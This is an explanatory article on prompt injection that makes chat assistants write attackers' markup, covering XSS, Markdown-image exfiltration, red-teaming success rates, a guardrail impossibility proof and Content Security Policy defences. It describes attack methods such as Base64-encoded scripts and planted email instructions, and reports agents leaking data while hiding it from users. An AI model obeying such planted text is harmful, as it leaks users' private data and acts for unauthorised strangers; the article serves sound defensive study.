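# Prompt injection that makes language models write attackers' code and markup, and what browser policy stops

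## How a model's reply becomes part of a web page

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people read its replies in a web browser. The product turns each reply into headings, bold words, tables, links and pictures, which the browser treats like any other part of the page. Some of the text that went into the reply may come from strangers, such as an email or a comment under an article. Markup is code that tells a program how to display text and what to load with it. A stranger who can word their text so that the model writes markup of their choosing has a way to put things into somebody else's page. Web developers were guarding against outsiders' markup long before language models existed, but the models give outsiders a new way to insert it.

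### What the model reads

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to summarize the week's emails about a supplier. The product puts this request into a longer text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that built the application on matters such as tone and the format of answers. It also includes any material the product has looked up. Engineers call this lookup retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context, so that the model can answer from them without retraining.

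Microsoft describes this sequence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office programs. Copilot takes the user's prompt from the app, adds text from files and other content it finds, a step Microsoft calls "grounding", and sends it all to the model. It then processes the response, including running security and compliance checks, and returns it to the app. According to Microsoft's support pages, the added material can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and whatever the user attaches. Copilot uses only content that the user already has permission to open, but that rule doesn't restrict who wrote it. An email from outside the company is therefore allowed, because users have permission to read their own inbox.

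Nothing in the context firmly separates the company's instructions from the stranger's email. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the templates developers use to combine trusted and untrusted text. According to the paper, the model gets "one flat token stream and must infer which spans are authoritative". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. A developer can put the email between special marks and add a note that everything between them is only data, but the marks and the note are also text in the same stream.

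Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author had no authority to instruct the model. In the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes the weakness to combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in something the model will read for its user, and may never interact with the application. NIST notes that indirect injection often harms the user.

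A script that a user coaxes out of a chatbot runs first in that user's own browser, where the user could have run it anyway. It endangers others only if the product shows them the same reply. With indirect injection, a victim who only asked for a summary receives the attacker's markup directly in their own browser.

### From characters to markup

The model's reply reaches the product as a string of characters, usually in small chunks as the model generates them. The string arrives as plain text, and the way the page handles it determines whether any of it becomes formatted text or a clickable link.

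HTML, the language of web pages, marks up text with tags in angle brackets. In the string `<b>budget</b>`, for example, the pair of "b" tags marks the word between them as bold. A page can display this string as plain text, so the reader sees all thirteen characters, including the tags. It can also pass the same string to the browser's HTML parser, which interprets the tags, so the reader sees only the word **budget** in bold.

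A developer chooses, in one line of code, whether the browser treats a model's reply as text or parses it as HTML. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) explains that a reply assigned to an element's `textContent` property stays text whatever it contains, while a reply assigned to `innerHTML` is parsed. Encoding has the same effect as `textContent`. It replaces HTML's special characters with codes, so the browser displays a left angle bracket instead of opening a tag. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security in products that use language models, recommends encoding model output before display for this reason.

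If a chat product displayed every reply as plain text, an attacker's tags would have no effect, but replies would also lose their headings, tables and working links, so chat products seldom do this. Models mostly format their replies in Markdown, a simpler notation than HTML. Double asterisks around a word make it bold, and a short pattern of brackets inserts a link or an image. A part of the product called the renderer converts the Markdown to HTML and places the result in the page. Some products do this on their own servers and others in the user's browser.

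Markdown can contain HTML tags, and what happens to them depends on the converter. TYPO3's *Rendering LLM Markdown server-side safely*, a guide for developers who use that content management system, warns that the converter league/commonmark lets raw HTML through unless the developer changes a setting. The guide calls the converter's configuration "a security boundary", though a developer might never look at it. The Markdown renderer from TanStack, a publisher of libraries for web developers, has the opposite default. It encodes raw HTML and removes link addresses that would run code, but leaves each application to set its own policy on outside images and links. The same reply can therefore produce working HTML in one product and harmless text in another because of how each product converts Markdown, regardless of the model.

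### Cleaning the markup

A carefully built product has a sanitiser between the renderer and the page, which removes dangerous elements and attributes from markup before display. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, a heading contains some words and an image with an event handler, an HTML attribute holding script that runs when something happens to the element, such as a click. The sanitiser keeps the heading and its words but removes the image, including its handler. Mozilla announced the standard built-in sanitiser in February 2026 with Firefox 148, the first browser to ship it. Until then, sites had to supply their own, often a library such as DOMPurify.

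When a reply is streamed, a dangerous tag may be split across two chunks that are each harmless alone, so Chrome for Developers recommends checking everything received so far whenever a new chunk arrives. In its sample code, the page stops displaying the reply once the sanitiser has removed anything. Chrome for Developers reasons that users can get a model to answer with markup of their own, so a site should handle the model's output like anything else users submit. In newer, broader advice, it recommends that developers treat all model output as untrusted.

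Developers can also configure how much a sanitiser removes. Mozilla's default removes the whole image, but a product that shows pictures in its answers needs a custom list that keeps images. With that list, the sanitiser would strip the event handler and leave an image with an ordinary address. No script could run from the image, but the browser would still fetch it.

### What a script in the page can do

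The browser now builds the page from the cleaned HTML. It creates the elements, fetches the images and other files they name, and runs any script that survived the cleaning. What that script may do depends on the page's origin, which is made up of the scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host (the server's name) and port (a number for the connection) in its address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards consortium W3C, gives the example of two pages on the same host, one loaded over HTTP and the other over HTTPS. The browser does not let either page read the other's contents.

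WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the standard that defines HTML, calls origins "the fundamental currency of the web's security model". The browser assumes that pages sharing an origin trust each other and gives them the same authority, but it treats pages from different origins as potentially hostile to each other. If a bank's site tries to examine a charity's page, the browser raises a security error. This separation lets a person keep a bank account open in one tab and a dubious site in another.

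Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that gets around that separation by letting an attacker's script run with the rights of someone else's page. Attackers can normally run scripts only on sites they control, as CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a chapter in a web security textbook, points out, and those scripts carry the attacker's own origin. A script that gets into a legitimate page carries that page's origin, so the browser treats it as one of the page's own scripts.

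According to MDN's reference page for web developers, *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, injected code can do anything that the site's own code can do. It can read and change everything on the site's loaded pages and whatever the site keeps in the browser's local storage. It can also send requests with the user's credentials, which the browser attaches as proof of login, so the server will generally treat those requests as the user's own. In a chat product, the injected code could open old conversations or change account settings, if the site's own code can do those things. XSS therefore lets an attacker act as the user, but only within that site, so a script in the chat page still cannot read a bank's page in another tab.

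MDN names two conditions for every XSS attack: the site accepts input that an attacker could have crafted, and it includes that input in a page without making sure that it cannot run as script. A language model changes only how the first condition is met. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) demonstrates this with a chat application. The attacker sent the script in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, so the message contained no tag for a filter to catch. The model decoded the script and included it in its reply, which the chat page rendered. The paper attributes the vulnerability to the unsafe rendering, since XSS occurs only if the browser receives the output as executable content. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of risks maintained by the web security foundation OWASP, does the same. This is encouraging for defenders, because developers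 know how to render untrusted content safely, whereas nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions.

### Data leaving without a script

Data can leave a page even when no script runs, so handling scripts safely is not enough. An image can be used for exfiltration, which means sending data to someone not entitled to it. *Bing Chat*, a 2023 post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how. The attacker plants text telling the model to end its answer with a Markdown image hosted on the attacker's server, and to append private text to the image's address. The renderer turns this into an HTML image element. To display the image, the browser requests it from the attacker's server, and the request contains the full address, including the private text. This works without the user clicking anything, and even if the server has no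 image to return.

The same-origin policy is little help here. *Browser security boundaries*, by the developer Copes, explains that the policy stops one origin from reading another's data. It does not stop a page from sending requests to other origins, and pages routinely load images from other people's servers.

The attack works only if the image reaches the page and the model has put the data into the image's address. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a test that distinguishes these two conditions. The researchers planted an image with a blank in its address for the user's email address, and a link with a blank for the user's ID. They gave half marks when the markup came through with the blanks unfilled. The attacker learns little from an unfilled image address except that somebody opened the answer.

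Exfiltration by image gives an attacker less than XSS does. The attacker gets only what the model had in its context and wrote into the image's address, and cannot act on the site as the user. But an office assistant's context may hold much of someone's correspondence, and the method needs nothing that looks like an attack on a browser, so a filter that searches for scripts will miss it. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running archive, the developer Simon Willison calls Markdown images a common form of the attack, and he was still adding new product cases in 2026.

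### Rules from the site to the browser

A content security policy (CSP) adds a check that, unlike the steps described so far, does not depend on the product's own code handling the reply correctly. It is a set of instructions that a site sends to the browser with a page, restricting which scripts may run there and where images and other resources may come from. The browser enforces the policy regardless of what the model wrote or the sanitiser missed. A CSP can address both harms because it can restrict both scripts and outgoing image requests, but it does so through separate rules, so a site can be strict about one and lax about the other. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, presents CSP as a second layer that limits the damage from an injection, and "not a replacement for careful input validation and output encoding". Mozilla, which began work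 on the standard in 2009, concedes that CSP never spread widely enough to protect most smaller sites, because existing sites need significant rebuilding before they can use it.

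## How untrusted text gets a model to write an attacker's markup

A content security policy matters only once the model has written something harmful. Attackers can't edit the product's code or pages, so they have to get the model to write the markup for them. They leave a request, often in ordinary words, where the model will read it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the Signaling System 7 standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. The article attributes many computer security flaws to the same mixing of data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a website form, and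 the database runs them.

Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database treats that text as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because they process both instructions and data as text from which to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection.

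Model developers have tried to add a boundary by tagging each part of the context with its role, such as user or tool output, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the tags create that boundary inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five role tags and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then gave a model a short conversation in which every line carried the user tag, including lines written in the style of the model's private reasoning. The classifier still identified the reasoning-style lines as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as when they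 carried the correct tag.

The classifier's readings also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, about 2% of those with the lowest readings for role confusion succeeded, compared with 70% of those with the highest. A model can therefore treat a line in an email much like a request from the user if it sounds like one, however the product tags the email.

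Markup also helps the attacker because asking for it looks innocent. A model might ignore a planted instruction because of where it came from, or because the action looks dangerous. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) deliberately used harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so that a model's knowledge of security could not hide a failure to consider where an instruction came from. A request to end a summary with a picture looks similarly harmless, because models routinely write links, tables and images.

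If the model complies, the product delivers the stranger's markup as part of its own page. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a component that uses its privileges on behalf of somebody who has none. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to design for that by giving a model that reads outsiders' emails no more privileges than the outsiders have.

### Why checking the input isn't enough

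In a classic case of cross-site scripting, a site copies a visitor's comment into a page unchanged, so checking the comment also checks what the browser will receive. A model writes new text, so a check on its input no longer covers its output.

Suppose an AI office assistant discards every email that contains an angle bracket, so that no HTML tag can reach the model. An email then arrives with a plain-English instruction to put the word "budget" in HTML bold. It contains no angle bracket, so it passes the filter, and the model's reply contains `<b>budget</b>`. Bold type is harmless, but an email that described a harmful tag in words would pass the filter in the same way.

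A filter that ensures the incoming text contains no tags is enough to keep them out of the page if the site copies that text unchanged. If a model processes the text first, its output can contain a tag even when the input doesn't, and the output also depends on the rest of the context and on chance. Checking the output for tags is far simpler than trying to reject every input that leads to one, since those inputs include ordinary sentences about formatting.

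Longer lists of forbidden input don't stop these attacks. The Base64 attack described earlier got past a filter because the model could decode it and the filter couldn't, and models have learned many other encodings. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, mentions an attack that drew a forbidden word as a picture in keyboard symbols and told the model how to read it. A model can also join fragments that are harmless separately. Even text in a payment reference, an unlikely place for code, has ended up as a running script in a bank's assistant. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

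The model can also put private text that the attacker doesn't have into an image's address, as in the Bing Chat attack. The attacker only has to describe the text, for example as "the user's email address", and doesn't need to know how the product stores it.

The model's own wording also helps the attacker. The model answers the user's question in the user's language and places the planted link or image inside an otherwise useful answer. An attacker writing a fixed comment could not tailor it to a conversation they had never seen.

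The attack can fail because the model may ignore the attacker's request or garble the result. Browsers can still render markup with some errors, but a script with a misplaced character may not run. However, an attacker who can send a hundred emails can tolerate many failures.

### How often planted instructions work

Most published tests measure whether planted text makes an agent take some action, such as sending a file, rather than whether it makes a model write tags into a web page. Both attacks begin when the model follows an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

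One of the most cited measurements is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It reports tests of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now two years old. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets planted instructions while doing a task for its user. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments.

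CAISI also found that repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate across five malicious goals from 57% on a single try to 80%. Models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed later without any change.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

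The half-percent rate is per attempt, and participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. But they could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Participants also chose where to spend their effort, so small differences between models mean little. Large differences held up when the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that spread this widely exploit weaknesses models share in how they follow instructions.

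An attacker who can revise an injection after seeing the model's response succeeds much more often than one who posts a fixed text. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using injections taken mostly from real websites. They first ran each injection unchanged against agents built on seven models. If it failed, other models used the failed attempt to rewrite the injection, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

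| Model behind the agent | Injection unchanged | After rewriting | After rewriting, where the goal was only to change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
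| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% |

The last column is the most relevant here, since an attacker's markup is part of an answer. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded much less often against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on 7.9% and 28.5% of tasks respectively. A product that only displays text may therefore face attacks that are easier to carry out but less damaging.

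Kurakin and colleagues published the newest figures in November 2026. In each of their 100 scenarios, an agent works on one task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last result it receives contains text asking for an unrelated action. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that exchanged notes and saw the scores of their earlier attempts. The group could query the target agent up to 320 times per scenario, and it succeeded only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

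When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted the attacks in 1 of 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10. Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by copies of itself, resisted in 87 scenarios for the first 150 queries and in 66 until the attacks ended. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so these rates are for the models alone, and a finished product may do better.

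### What training and detection achieve

Newer models resist prompt injection better, probably in large part because of their training. Dziemian and colleagues found that resistance depended more on a model's family and how its developer had trained it than on its general ability. Their replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, weaker Gemini models used as attackers never beat Gemini 4 Argon in their first 150 queries. The stronger attacker then beat it in 13 scenarios. Better models therefore help attackers as well as defenders, so a defender can't assume that a good score will last.

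A separate defence is to have a classifier look for planted instructions before the main model acts on them. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models pages with and without injections. GPT-6 Astra classified about 91% of the pages correctly but raised a false alarm on about 14% of the harmless ones, which would be a nuisance in an assistant that reads a whole inbox. A small detector that the researchers trained only for this job was right on 98% of HTML pages, with false alarms on 1.4%. Its accuracy fell to 93% when it read the same pages as Markdown. The researchers tested the injections as they had collected them, so these scores are little evidence of how well detectors would work against an attacker who keeps rewording the text until it gets through.

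A model may follow an injected instruction even if it can detect the injection. Researchers tested 15 models and found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction planted in a page during a task, the same model flagged that page when separately asked to look for attacks. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed, finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers that keep an AI system within its operator's policy. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements without a proof.

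Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every such checker, some true statement about the prompts a policy forbids has no proof the checker will accept.

The argument first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding a harmless sentence to one makes a longer forbidden prompt. For any number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*" is true of infinitely many of these prompts, because only finitely many programs have length *n* or less and each outputs at most one prompt.

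Suppose the checker could verify that statement for some *x*. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepted. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for a large enough *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no program that short can output. Because of this contradiction, the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, though it is true of infinitely many.

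The proof assumes that everything the system decides is a computation, that the checker never accepts a falsehood, and that prompts can be any length. Real models have a limited context window, and Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them. A length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the bad ones could exist in principle, but Vassilev argues that nobody has the resources to test every prompt.

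NIST concludes that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules, which goes further than the theorem does. The statement that defeats the checker is about the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving any such statement. For example, a system that refused every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could make it disregard its rules. The same paper gives stronger support for NIST's conclusion when it argues informally that a useful system has to accept ordinary language, and that a finite set of rules can't anticipate all the ways of hiding an intention in it. The paper is mainly about users who try to extract forbidden information, although Vassilev also mentions misleading documents that a system retrieves.

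This is consistent with the evidence that training and detection work. The proof doesn't show how to find a successful prompt or estimate how long the search would take, and better defences make that search harder. Vassilev advises continuing to look for new attacks, updating the guardrails as attacks are found, and limiting the damage when one gets through. The aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

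Some protections, such as encoding a reply before display, don't require anyone to recognize a bad prompt at all.

### Persuading the model or blocking the request

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay compared defences aimed at the model with defences that control the network. Their agent automatically fetched a preview of any web page its user mentioned. The user asked for a summary, and the page contained an instruction to send private data from the agent's context to an outside server. The researchers varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the data was sent in one request or split across several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

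The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw showed no sign of the attack. Splitting the data across requests made each one look less suspicious, but the attack failed more often because the model had more steps to get right.

The researchers next tested defences against a version of the attack that always worked, with 30 runs for each test. A system prompt telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the attack's success rate to 67%. Tags marking the content as untrusted data made no difference on their own. Using both reduced the rate to 57%, but the difference from the system prompt alone was only three runs and could be chance. A list of permitted domains, enforced outside the model, stopped every attempt.

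The gap between 57% and zero is to be expected, because the attacker's domain wasn't on the allowlist. The test does show that the block held while the model was still trying to send the data in every run. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might instead go through a legitimate site that the list allows. They also tested filters that searched outgoing addresses for secrets. No data got out, but those results are hard to interpret because the model made far fewer attempts in those runs, even though the filters, as the paper describes them, changed nothing that the model read.

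The percentages don't carry over to current products. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and made the attack easy by placing the secret directly in its context and giving it almost no other instructions. A stronger model might follow the system prompt more reliably. The domain list would work the same way with any model, because it acts on the request after the model has produced its output.

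A content security policy applies the same principle to images and other resources that a page loads in the browser. It would not have stopped this attack, because the agent's own software, rather than a page in a browser, sent the request.

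## What a strict content security policy blocks and allows

A server normally sends a content security policy in an HTTP header, one of the lines of settings that accompany a page. The policy consists of directives, each of which names something a page can do, such as run scripts or load images, and lists what the site permits. When the page tries to do one of these things, the browser first checks the relevant directive.

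When an attacker uses an image to exfiltrate data, the request for the image carries the data, so the browser has to block the request before sending it. Under W3C's specification, the browser checks a request "before it hits the network" and again at every redirect. If the policy forbids an image, the browser never requests it, and the private text in its address is not sent.

These are the directives most relevant to a page that displays a model's replies:

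| Directive | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| `script-src` | Scripts, whether they are in separate files, in the page itself, in event handlers or in link addresses |
| `img-src` | Where images may come from |
| `connect-src` | Requests that scripts make in the background, and the "ping" that a link can send when a user clicks it |
| `style-src` | Stylesheets, and styles written in the page itself |
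| `frame-src` | Other pages that the page embeds in frames |
| `object-src` | Plug-in content |
| `form-action` | Where forms may send what a user enters |
| `base-uri` | The base address that the browser uses to complete shortened addresses |
| `default-src` | Scripts, images, fonts, video and other resources that have no directive of their own in the policy |

The value `'none'` permits nothing, and `'self'` permits the site's own origin. A site can also list hosts by name. A star at the start of a host name covers all its subdomains, and a star alone covers every ordinary web address.

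If a policy has no `img-src` directive, the browser applies `default-src` to images. If `default-src` is missing too, images may come from anywhere. The same rule applies to scripts, connections, styles, frames and plug-ins, each with its own directive. `form-action` and `base-uri` do not fall back to `default-src`, so a policy must include `form-action` to restrict where forms can be submitted, even if `default-src` is `'none'`.

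### How the browser decides whether a script may run

A strict policy approves individual scripts with a nonce or a hash, instead of listing the hosts that scripts can come from. The server puts the nonce both in the policy and in the `nonce` attribute of each script element that the site's developers wrote, and the browser runs a script if the two values match. W3C requires the server to generate a new nonce every time it sends the policy, and recommends using at least 128 random bits so that nobody can guess it.

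The server chooses the nonce when the user opens the page, so an attacker who planted an email beforehand can't know it. The model can't supply it either, even if it follows the attacker's instructions exactly, unless the developers have let the nonce into its context.

A hash is a short fingerprint that the browser calculates from a script's text. The policy lists the fingerprints of the site's own scripts. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so a new script written by a model won't match any on the list.

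When the page's HTML or one of its scripts calls for a script file, the browser goes through these steps:

1. If the script element carries a nonce that is in the policy, the browser allows the script.
2. If the element carries a hash that is in the policy, the browser allows the script, provided that the file matches the hash when it arrives.
3. If the policy contains the keyword `'strict-dynamic'`, the browser allows an element that a running script created directly, and refuses one that came from parsing HTML.
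4. If the policy doesn't contain that keyword, the browser compares the file's address with the hosts in the policy.

The rules for code written in the page itself are similar, except that there is no address to compare. Event handlers can't carry a nonce, and neither can `javascript:` links, whose addresses contain code that runs when the user clicks. A policy that relies on nonces therefore blocks all of them, including the site's own. Google's developer guide *Strict CSP* tells sites to rewrite both kinds of code before adopting such a policy.

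The browser decides whether to run a script by checking its nonce, its hash, its address and how the element got into the page, regardless of who wrote the script or what it does. It therefore treats a script from a language model like one that a person typed into a comment box. This makes the policy useful against prompt injection, even though its designers didn't have that in mind. The policy doesn't have to recognize an attack, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker. But the browser will also run any script that the site approves by mistake.

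The `'strict-dynamic'` keyword exists because modern pages load scripts that load further scripts, often from hosts the site's developers don't know about. With the keyword, an approved script can load other scripts, and the browser ignores any list of allowed script hosts. In W3C's example, an approved script creates one script with the browser's `createElement` function and writes another into the page as HTML. The browser loads the first but blocks the second.

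This distinction suits a chat page, because a model's reply normally enters the page as HTML. It offers no protection if an approved script takes an address from the reply and creates a script element for it. W3C warns developers to look for such code and advises against using the keyword on sites that don't need it.

### Nine model outputs under two policies

The example below uses two policies. Policy A is the standard strict policy from Google's web.dev guide *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*. The server replaces `{RANDOM}` with the nonce.

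```
script-src 'nonce-{RANDOM}' 'strict-dynamic';
object-src 'none';
base-uri 'none';
```

The last line prevents an attack on the site's own scripts. Developers often shorten a script's address to something like `/good.js`, and the browser adds the site's name. An HTML `base` element changes the name the browser adds. If an attacker could insert one, the browser would fetch `good.js` from the attacker's server and run it, because the script element has a valid nonce.

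Policy B keeps these three lines and adds limits on everything else:

```
default-src 'none';
img-src 'self';
connect-src 'self';
style-src 'self';
frame-src 'none';
form-action 'self';
```

Suppose a model's reply contains markup that an attacker chose, the sanitiser misses it, and the page passes it to the browser's HTML parser. The table applies the rules in W3C's current draft, dated May 2026, to nine things the reply might contain.

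| What the model wrote | Policy A | Policy B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script in the page itself, without the nonce | Stops it | Stops it | It has no approved nonce or hash |
| An event handler | Stops it | Stops it | A nonce can't approve an event handler |
| A link to a `javascript:` address | Stops the code | Stops the code | A nonce can't approve a link address |
| A script file on an outside server | Stops it | Stops it | It came from HTML and has no approved nonce or hash |
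| An image on an outside server | Allows it | Stops it | Only B has `img-src` |
| A stylesheet on an outside server | Allows it | Stops it | Only B has `style-src` |
| A form that sends data to an outside server | Allows it | Stops the sending | Only B has `form-action` |
| An ordinary link to an outside site | Allows it | Allows it | No directive restricts ordinary links |
| A false notice in plain HTML | Allows it | Allows it | It runs no code and requests nothing |

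Policy A blocks anything that would run code, which prevents the most damaging attacks. It doesn't stop the image attack on Bing Chat described earlier, because that attack uses no script and Policy A doesn't restrict images.

A content security policy can be called strict without preventing exfiltration through images. W3C defines a strict policy by how it approves scripts and restricts the base address, and the definition doesn't mention images. Google's automated page checker, Lighthouse, looks for `script-src`, `object-src` and `base-uri`, according to web.dev's *Ensure CSP is effective against XSS attacks*. A chat product could pass that check and still let a reply leak the user's correspondence through any image address.

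An outside stylesheet's address can carry data just as an image's can, and its rules can also reveal what is on the page. For example, a stylesheet can make the browser load a background image from the attacker's server only if an attribute on the page starts with "a", and the attacker then learns whether it does. W3C describes how attackers could use this method to steal a nonce piece by piece. The standard now hides nonces from stylesheets, but other attributes remain readable.

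An attack that uses a form works only if the user fills it in. The attacker might have the model write a box that looks like part of the product and asks the user to confirm their password. Under Policy B, the box still appears, but the browser won't send its contents to an outside server.

### What the wider policy still permits

Policy B can't stop an ordinary link, because W3C's rules restrict where a form can send the user but not where a link can. A link's address, like an image's, can contain private text, but the attacker receives it only if the user clicks. HTML also has a refresh instruction that moves the page to a new address without a click. The rules treat that as ordinary navigation too, so the sanitiser has to remove the instruction.

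A content security policy also can't block text for being false. If an attacker gets the model to tell the user that their account is locked, the browser will still display the message.

The `default-src 'none'` line in Policy B covers less obvious ways of sending data. W3C gives the example of a policy that forbids all images, scripts and fonts but has no `default-src`. Data can still leave through a prefetch, in which the browser downloads something the user may need later. A video request would also work. One permissive directive can make the other restrictions ineffective, since an attacker needs only one way to send data out. For example, a policy with `default-src 'none'` and `img-src *` lets data go to any server inside an image's address.

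Host lists also have weaknesses. If a site permits only one folder on a shared host, the browser ignores the folder restriction when a request reaches that host through a redirect. W3C accepted this gap because checking the folder after a redirect would have let a malicious site learn where other sites redirect their users. A permitted host may also pass data on to someone else, which is how data left Microsoft 365 Copilot.

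Policy B also makes a product worse. Answers can't show pictures from the web unless the company fetches them through its own servers. The browser also refuses styles written into the HTML, which some tools use to lay out formulas or colour source code. It may be reasonable to drop a restriction that blocks a feature, but Policy A already contains everything that most guides ask for, so a company can drop restrictions without noticing what it has given up.

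### How sites lose the protection

The easiest way to weaken a policy is to add `'unsafe-inline'` to the script directive. This permits code written directly in the page, including event handlers, so a script from the model's reply can run too. Developers often add it because their site has old inline code that would otherwise stop working.

Including `'unsafe-inline'` in a policy isn't always a mistake. Google's sample policy contains it alongside a nonce and `'strict-dynamic'`. Current browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the same directive has a nonce or hash, so it takes effect only in browsers too old to support nonces. Someone assessing a product therefore has to read the whole directive.

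The same sample contains `'unsafe-eval'`, which browsers don't ignore. It lets the page's scripts run a string of text as code, usually with the `eval` function. If a product asks its model for chart settings and passes the answer to `eval`, an attacker who can influence the answer can run code in the page, even though every script element has a valid nonce. Policy A leaves the keyword out, so the browser would block the call to `eval`.

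Some sites never enforce their policy, so it doesn't protect them from attacks. Their servers send it in the `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header, which makes the browser report violations without blocking them. W3C intends this header for a trial period, so that developers can find out what a new policy would break. Lighthouse warns developers when it finds no policy in force.

The reports are still useful for a chat product, because a report of a blocked script may mean that a model wrote executable markup and the sanitiser missed it. Developers should encode the reports before viewing them, because they can contain the beginning of the attacker's script.

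A server can also approve the attacker's script by accident. According to Google's guide, some template systems add the nonce to script elements automatically. This is safe if the system adds it only to elements in the developers' own template. But if the system adds it to every script element in the finished page, after the model's reply has been inserted, the attacker's script gets the nonce too, and the browser can't distinguish it from the developers' scripts.

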